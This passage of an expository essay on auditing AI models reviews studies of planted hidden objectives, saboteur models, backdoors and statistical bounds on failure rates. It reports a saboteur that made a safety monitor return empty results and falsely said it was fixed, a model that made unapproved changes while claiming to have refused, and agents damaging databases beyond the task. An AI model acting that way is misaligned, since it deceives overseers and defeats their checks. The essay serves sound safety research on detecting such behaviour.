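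| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

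The three best tools all work from outside the model. A second model helps by writing many varied prompts for the technique, and without this helper the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

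The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool the agent had. Averaged over all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from chats and had the stronger training. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

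Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did. One model with a planted behavior cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Detection rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

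AuditBench does not measure false alarms. The agent works from the premise that there is something to find, and it succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. On a harmless model it would presumably still make ten guesses, all of them wrong. An auditor using such an agent for certification would need some way to check its guesses. The table below shows how a failed search would change a 10% prior, assuming a perfect check and therefore no false alarms.

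| Method and planted models | Detection rate | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a natural language autoencoder, hidden objective | 12–15% | 8.6–8.9% |
| Many pooled agents, hidden objective | 42% | 6.1% |
| Average over all tools, hardest AuditBench models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Best tool, all AuditBench models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest AuditBench models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

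These detection rates are also less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The 896 attempts per configuration give a precise average over these 14 behaviours but little information about a fifteenth. Suppose the 14 were an independent random sample of the behaviours an auditor cares about, and a better method found them all. A method that misses a share *m* of such behaviours would find all 14 with probability (1 − *m*)¹⁴, which is 5% when *m* is about 0.19. At 95% confidence, a method with a perfect record on AuditBench might still miss up to 19% of such behaviours. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model had such a behaviour, and the method then found nothing, the chance could still be as high as 2.1%.

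### An audit of overt saboteurs

AuditBench tests a simple research agent, whereas *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

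The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. In one transcript, a crashing safety monitor needed repair. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that the service was fixed.

Without the researcher, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged incriminating transcripts when it scored them one at a time, but it lost track of them when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An earlier red-teaming agent from Anthropic, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, also produced many transcripts for a person to review. Replacing that person with a summary could greatly lower the detection rate.

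Finding three saboteurs out of three is compatible with missing up to 63% of such models, by the same calculation as for the 14 behaviours. The researcher put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur below 50%. That was low enough to sort the five models correctly, but a certificate of absence would need a probability far below 50%.

The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well as the released models, the saboteurs' scores alone would have been enough to identify them. The test was easier because the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic and, above all, because their sabotage was overt. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to audit. An auditor might then have to compare average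 performance across many tasks instead of looking for an incriminating transcript, and the researchers have not seen their agents do this effectively.

### What more access buys

The results so far seem to conflict on whether access helps auditors. The team without access lost the auditing game, but the best tools in AuditBench worked from outside the model. This is probably partly because access in the game included the training data, which no tool in AuditBench could search. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better with only the data from the model's initial training than with all of it. The agents expected misalignment to come from later training, so when they had that data, they mostly searched it and missed the Oxford documents.

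Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off by training small neural networks to do three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many examples the network got and how large it was. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, the networks audited small classifiers that the researchers had trained. In the lie-detection task, they audited four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

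For the manipulation and lie-detection tasks, the score is the probability that the auditor ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1.

| Audit task | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap in a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Reduces the error by 0.01–0.03 | Reduces the error by 0.04–0.10, if the auditor's network is large enough |
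| Detecting that a developer reported the response to a different input | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the auditor sees only predictions |
| Detecting lies by language models | The last hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

The fairness result supports Cen and Alur's view that outputs are often enough for an audit of bias, since the gap is a property of the outputs. In the manipulation task, the developer chooses a false response that looks plausible, so the auditor can't detect the manipulation from the final prediction alone, however many examples it has. For lies, more data only partly made up for missing access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor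 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. Using a larger network added little.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three resources instead of arguing only about access. That seems sensible for lie detection, where one layer gives nearly all the benefit and a company might share it more readily than the whole model. But the exchange rates apply only to this way of auditing, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

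Results also depend on which lies the auditor wants to catch. All the lies in the training examples came from models instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested the networks on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something a user could misuse, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind it fell almost to chance. More training examples often made this worse, probably because the networks learned details specific to instructed lies.

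### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

That drop suggests, more generally, that a method's success on planted models may not carry over to properties that arise on their own. There are good reasons to think planted properties are easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a natural problem might be more spread out. Planting can also leave accidental traces. When Treutlein and colleagues gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities. They think this may be a side effect of training the saboteur on the answers of a model with secret instructions.

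In other ways, planted properties may be harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models were trained to withstand questioning about their behaviour, and a model that acquired a flaw by accident would not have had this training.

Auditors can plant the same property in several ways and see how much the detection rate changes, as AuditBench does. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates future frontier models, so they recommend validating tools on many kinds of model. I think an auditor claiming that a property is absent should use the detection rate for the hardest kind, unless there is evidence that the audited model resembles an easier one. That rate is 22.2% for the average AuditBench tool. The rate for a natural property could be lower still, since it could be harder to detect.

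Another reply is to test the methods on properties that no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used open Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they know the facts. It tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and checked their answers against over 1,500 facts. The techniques that most reliably produced more truthful answers were dropping the chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers to other questions, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated topics. None of the three eliminated false answers.

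The best tool in AuditBench also relied on dropping the chat format, so at least one technique works on both planted and unplanted concealment. To detect lies, the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own answers, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate, which is more encouraging than the poor transfer Goyal and colleagues found.

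The comparison has limits. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so the test favours secrets that the models already reveal some of the time. The models' developers also trained them to censor these subjects, so the concealment is deliberate even though the researchers did not plant it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both planted and accidental behaviours. The method is to fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere faster than a model that doesn't. This difference disappears if too few parameters can change, because neither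 model learns anything, or if too many can, because both learn the behaviour equally well.

Five models had a planted behaviour that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would check the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but fine-tuning 5% of the trainable parameters distinguished all five from their harmless counterparts. The same method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. The researchers had chosen these seven because they clearly showed their behaviour, so the result is not a detection rate for AuditBench as a whole.

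The method detected both accidental behaviours, which were Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress after several turns of conversation and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, Qwen's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score when all of them could change. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large automated search had not found in Qwen.

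Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test suspicions that the auditor already has. Tests on natural behaviours are also biased, and running more of them would not remove the bias, because researchers can score a method only on behaviours that someone has already found. Both of Kane and colleagues' accidental cases came from earlier studies. A behaviour that every current method misses would never be in the test, so the detection rate for natural behaviours will tend to look higher than it is.

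## What testing from outside cannot rule out

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs cannot rule out every harmful behaviour by testing. Suppose the auditor asks a finite number of questions and the model answers all of them harmlessly. Another possible model would give the same answers to those questions but a harmful answer to one that the auditor didn't ask. The auditor can't tell from the outputs which of the two models they tested. Asking more questions rules out some of these alternative models, but never all of them.

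Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this argument in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They consider a company that knows which questions the auditor asked and can afterwards switch to any model that gives the same answers. The auditor wants to measure a property such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random, because the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another.

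Training tends to make a model answer similar questions in similar ways. An auditor can use this regularity to generalise from tested questions to untested ones, but it is an assumption that the answers alone can't establish. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

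### A secret trigger

Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one particular string of 128 random bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An auditor who tries a trillion of them at random has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the right one.

Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help if the answers contain no hint of the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers triggers placed at random, so that any given question has probability *ε* of being a trigger. An auditor who asks *m* questions finds one with probability at most *mε*, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers.

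Most hidden conditions are much easier to find than a 128-bit string. Oak's password was a two-space indentation, which an auditor might use by accident. The secret string is the extreme case, useful because it separates two claims that are easy to confuse.

### Rare and impossible

An auditor who finds no harmful behaviour might want to certify either of the following, where *D* is a stated distribution of prompts:

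- **Average case:** a prompt drawn at random from *D* produces the behaviour with probability below *p*.
- **Worst case:** no prompt produces the behaviour.

Random testing can support the average-case claim. For the model with the secret trigger, the average-case claim is true of any ordinary collection of prompts, even when *p* is tiny, but the worst-case claim is false.

The average-case claim's usefulness depends on who chooses the prompts. People who use the model for homework and email will never type the string, so a certificate that the behaviour is extremely rare is enough for them. But someone who knows the string can produce the behaviour every time. The certificate is still true, because it never covered prompts chosen by that person, but it gives no protection against someone who has the string.

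Attackers don't always need secret information about a model to break its safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began with open models. Attackers used the open models' public weights to search for strings that broke those models' safeguards, then tried the same strings on the closed models. These strings often look like gibberish, so random samples of ordinary prompts would almost never include them. An auditor concerned about misuse therefore needs at least a claim about what deliberate searching would find within a stated elicitation budget.

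### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The secret trigger was a thought experiment, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer could hide something similar in a working classifier. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that judges loan applications. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. A hidden mechanism of this kind is called a backdoor.

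The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest company's models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of *n*, a security parameter that works like the length of a key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for every *k*. Black-box undetectability covers tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that use the weights.

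The main proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is computationally infeasible. A model could therefore recognise a signed input without containing anything that would help an auditor produce one. An efficient method for finding a triggering input would also forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme is secure. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist.

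The results differ in what the auditor can see and in which models they cover.

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor cannot do efficiently | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Distinguish the backdoored model from the original | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Outputs and weights | Find an input on which the two models differ, although the auditor may notice that there is a backdoor | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
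| Outputs, weights and training data | Tell whether there is a backdoor | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer | Certain well-studied problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard |

The difference between the last two rows matters for certification. An auditor who notices an unexplained mechanism in the weights can withhold the certificate without finding the input that activates it, but the simple networks in the last row show no such mechanism.

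The dishonest company in the last row also runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Proof that the right program ran on the right data would not be enough, because the auditor would also need to know where the random numbers came from.

Further training might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same outputs but standard training doesn't change it. An auditor would probably be suspicious of a model that training had no effect on. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors in the simple networks can survive further training.

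Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out an efficient black-box test that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors, regardless of who trained it. They concern a developer who plants a backdoor deliberately, and don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable ones. The strongest theorem doesn't cover the large networks behind today's language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. Many attackers can't change a model's weights and can only add bad examples to its training data. Kaneko considers attackers whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If training teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this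 way.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was designed to be hard to learn.

The result is of limited help to an auditor. The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which an auditor is unlikely to have before an incident. The result also covers reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. It excludes attackers who control the weights or the random numbers, and these include the developer under audit.

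### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Since finding a backdoor in a model can be infeasible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. A defender sees the model's full description and one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
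2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, *f*\*, from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the normal one.

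When the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore be almost certain of winning when *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

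The winning strategy is to learn a fresh copy of the function and check whether it agrees with the original:

1. Draw some random inputs and record the function's answers to them.
2. Use those answers to predict the function's answer to the suspicious input.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual answer.
4. Repeat with new random inputs and take a majority vote.

The predictions usually match on a normal input but usually differ on a trigger, because the random inputs probably missed the few places where the attacker changed the function. The defender needs many more than *d* examples to learn the function well, but fewer than about 1/*ε* to avoid the altered inputs, which is possible only if *dε* is small.

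Rarer triggers are therefore harder to find by testing but easier to recognise when they arrive as inputs. For a class with a VC dimension of a trillion, if the attacker has altered the model's behaviour on one input in a billion, *dε* is 1,000 and the theorem guarantees the defender no better than chance. If the fraction is one in 2¹²⁸, *dε* is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ and the defender is almost certain to win.

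But the general strategy takes exponential time, so that defender might need an impractical amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask when an efficient defender can win if the altered fraction is small enough. The table compares whether an efficient defender can win with whether an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Triggers efficiently detectable? |
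|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| Small decision trees with uniformly random inputs | Unknown, from random examples alone | Yes |
| An artificial class built from random functions | No | Yes |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under the same assumptions |

Efficient learning is thus enough for efficient detection, but it isn't always necessary. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, following a branch that ends in an answer. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs a long branch, because few inputs reach the end of one. The defender can measure the length of the branch that the suspicious input follows, without learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, since it examines how the function computed its answer. A similar defence for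 neural networks would be a strong reason to give auditors access to activations, but no one has yet shown how to build one with comparable guarantees.

The negative result for circuits relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to reverse-engineer.

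The positive results don't transfer directly to ordinary models either. Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Such a model's trigger would arise from its architecture and training data, not from a random choice. Training a fresh copy may not help, because a similar learning process produced the problem. But the developer, unlike the defender in the game, has the whole training history, which might make detection feasible.

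### The case against black-box audits

Besides the finite-query argument, Casper and colleagues give several reasons, of varying strength, for auditors to see inside a model. Cen and Alur instead defend black-box audits, although they allow for further access when an audit needs it.

Black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors. This is a good objection to worst-case claims but a much weaker one to average-case claims, for which a random sample can be enough. The backdoor theorems show that seeing the weights does not completely solve the problem either.

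Outputs also come from the whole system, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer. Testing a version without the filters would settle this without requiring access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can fix a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur prefer outputs as evidence because code and training data only suggest how a system will behave. But their argument works only if the company gives the auditor the same model it gives the public. The manipulation task of Goyal and colleagues showed that internal access is useful when the company might cheat.

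White-box access also allows stronger attacks. An auditor can use gradients to find changes to an input that would move the model towards a harmful answer, instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger with text. If the model stays safe under such attacks, the assurance is stronger, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no text that could put the model in that state.

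Casper and colleagues concede that gradient attacks are harder on language models, because text changes in whole tokens, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. But white-box searches find different failures, including gibberish strings that a person would never think to try. That seems a sufficient reason to use both white-box searches and human-written prompts.

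Their argument that internals can help show what a model lacks is weaker. Their example is an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to pander on that basis. But a capable model almost certainly represents what the user has just said, whether or not it panders, so the test would rarely clear a model that does not pander. And if one classifier failed, another decoder might still succeed.

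Fine-tuning provides a much better argument against relying on black-box access. Further training has repeatedly brought out abilities that prompts did not, as it did with Oak, and an auditor who can only send prompts can't try it. This alone makes black-box access inadequate for certifying that a model would lack a dangerous capability even after someone stole its weights.

Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Cen and Alur reply that auditing procedures can't scale if auditors have to tailor them to every system. This concern is reasonable for hiring software, which thousands of employers may use, but less so for the few companies that train frontier models. Even with access to training data, auditors who check datasets separately can miss the risk of a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and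 colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data.

Deeper access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers may learn how to bypass them, and that this information could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without letting the auditor copy the weights, or secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes, so black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a step change in capabilities may call for white-box access.

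Casper and colleagues acknowledge that wider access is necessary for rigorous audits but not sufficient. Auditors don't always get even the minimum access that Cen and Alur recommend. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

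## What clean samples prove

Random tests can support an average-case claim. If the behaviour never appears in them, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

### The zero-failure bound

Call each occurrence of the behaviour a failure, and suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of uses. One random test is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate *α* and finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

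(1 − *p*)ⁿ = *α*, so *p* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about −ln(*α*)/*n*. For *α* = 5%, −ln(*α*) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails in at most 0.1% of uses. If people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million clean tests.

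The 95% confidence level describes the audit method. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such audits would produce a clean record. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing, so it may not be 95%. The 0.1% is an upper confidence limit, not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be 0.09% or one in a billion.

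### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson limits extend the same reasoning to records with failures. If the auditor sees *x* failures in *n* tests, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *x* or fewer failures would have probability *α*:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = *α*, summing over *k* from 0 to *x*.

The lower limit solves the same equation with the sum running from *x* to *n*, so it is the value at which *x* or more failures would have probability *α*. The table gives both limits for 3,000 tests, each at 95% confidence.

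| Failures | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.158% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.210% |
| 5 | 0.066% | 0.350% |
| 10 | 0.181% | 0.565% |

A single failure raises the upper limit by more than half, though a certificate with a threshold of 0.2% would survive it.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each limit, which raises the upper limit for a clean record from 0.100% to 0.123%. A certificate of absence needs only the upper limit, so a one-sided limit is reasonable if the auditor chose it before seeing the results.

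### Random draws from a stated population

The limit covers only the population from which the auditor drew the tests. If 1% of real uses are of a kind that the auditor's method could never have drawn, the model might fail in all of them, so the limit for real use rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

The auditor has to sample both prompts and answers at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

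| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One random answer to each of 3,000 random prompts supports the bound for the average over prompts. Tests that always use the most probable token don't support it, because their answers are not random draws from what users will see. Even with random answers, the average is a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps resubmitting the same request. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

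The sampling settings are also part of the population. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. A certificate based on samples at 0.7 would not cover a user who can raise the temperature.

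### Related prompts and repeated runs

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ multiplies the probabilities of separate tests, which is valid only if the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 100 paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and the model treats all paraphrases of a question alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on *p* is 9.5%.

Most cases are less extreme. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if the tests are independent and 1 if every test in a group has the same result. With *m* runs of each task, *n* runs in total give roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs.

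Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured this correlation for AI agents working in a simulated company's databases. The agents did 20 tasks repeatedly, and a program compared the database before and after each run to find damage the task did not authorise. Across the 100 combinations of model and task outside the development set, the correlation was 0.212. The table applies that figure to 3,000 clean runs. The limits are rough because the formula is meant for averages, not clean records.

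| How the auditor spends 3,000 runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tasks, one run each | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300 tasks, ten runs each | about 1,030 | 0.29% |
| 30 tasks, 100 runs each | about 136 | 2.2% |

The auditor can't estimate *ρ* from a clean record because every result in it is the same, so the estimate has to come from other models or tasks.

New tasks are more useful than repeated runs for a claim about the average, but a claim about a particular task requires repeated runs. Khurdi found no task on which any model caused damage every time. In the 13 development pairs of model and task that sometimes produced damage, a single run would have missed it 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% for the held-out models, but it came from only five pairs, fewer than the minimum Khurdi had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one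 task. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

Khurdi concludes that task audits before deployment cannot certify an agent that takes actions. That seems too strong for claims about averages, since running each of 3,000 randomly drawn tasks once would bound the average rate of damage even if each task's outcome were random. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce frequent and unpredictable damage, so the 80% figure may not apply to ordinary work.

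The finding that no task fails every time also rests on a small clean sample. None of the five held-out pairs with damage failed on every run, which shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most 45% of such pairs do. The rule of three would give 60%, because it is a poor approximation for samples this small.

### Failures the grader misses

A test counts as clean when the grader, a person or a program, finds nothing wrong. If the model fails at a rate *p* and the grader catches a fraction *s* of failures, the clean record only shows that *s* × *p* is below 0.1%. The limit on *p* is then 0.1%/*s*, which is 0.125% for a grader that catches 80% of failures and 0.2% for one that catches half.

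The auditor also has to estimate *s*. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, the 95% lower limit on *s* is about 72%, and the limit on *p* becomes 0.14%. Each limit has a 5% error rate, so the combined claim could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

As with planted models, the known failures have to resemble the ones that matter. In 12 of 16 runs of one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made a change without the required approval while saying it had refused. Anyone grading the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. For that kind of failure, *s* is zero, so no number of clean tests limits *p*.

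Checking the database can still miss damage if the check is too narrow. The checking program that came with the simulated company covered only a few fields. On the same task, the three held-out models caused damage in 20 runs, and the program scored 18 of those runs as successes because the damage was outside the fields it checked.

A grader can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never fails has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a flag. Someone has to review the flagged answers, and a reviewer who expects false alarms may dismiss a real failure.

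### Stopping and starting again

An auditor who finds a failure may be tempted to discard the batch and start a new one, which gives the model another chance to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing any one batch of 3,000 tests. If the auditor runs up to five batches and reports the first clean one, the model's chance of passing rises to 23%. If a developer instead patches the model after each failure and submits up to five versions, but the patches don't change the failure rate, the chance that one version gets the certificate is also 23%.

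Stopping early is harmless as long as every test so far has been clean. After *n* clean tests, the auditor can claim that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, that claim is false only when the record has stayed clean for more than 3/*p* tests, which happens at most 5% of the time however the auditor decides when to stop. After a failure, this bound no longer holds. An auditor who then keeps testing until the Clopper–Pearson limit looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time, so the auditor should fix the number of tests in advance.

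### Many properties at once

Auditors often use one set of tests to look for many kinds of failure. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study how common the most frequent kind that never appeared could still be. With *M* kinds on the list, a simple method divides the error rate equally among them. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = *α*/*M* gives a limit of about

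ln(*M*/*α*)/*n*.

For 50 properties and 3,000 tests, the limit is ln(1,000)/3,000, or about 0.23%. It grows slowly with the number of properties, reaching only 0.38% for 5,000. Splitting the 3,000 tests among the 50 properties, with 60 tests for each, raises the limit to about 11%.

Colombi and colleagues point out that correcting only for the properties that never appeared makes the auditor's limit unreliable, because the data determined which properties those were. They also prove that no method that works for all possible failure rates can improve on a limit of order ln(*K*/*α*)/*n*, where *K* is the number of properties that never appeared.

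The correction is necessary if the auditor will certify each clean property regardless of the others. If the auditor commits to certifying only when all 50 are clean in the same 3,000 tests, a limit of 0.1% for each is valid without it. A false certificate would require the worst property to stay clean in every test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

An open-ended list such as "any harmful behaviour" is harder. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list is infinite, no useful limit calculated before seeing the data is always valid. A limit that uses the data is possible if the rates of all the kinds of failure have a finite sum.

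### A trial that found no difference

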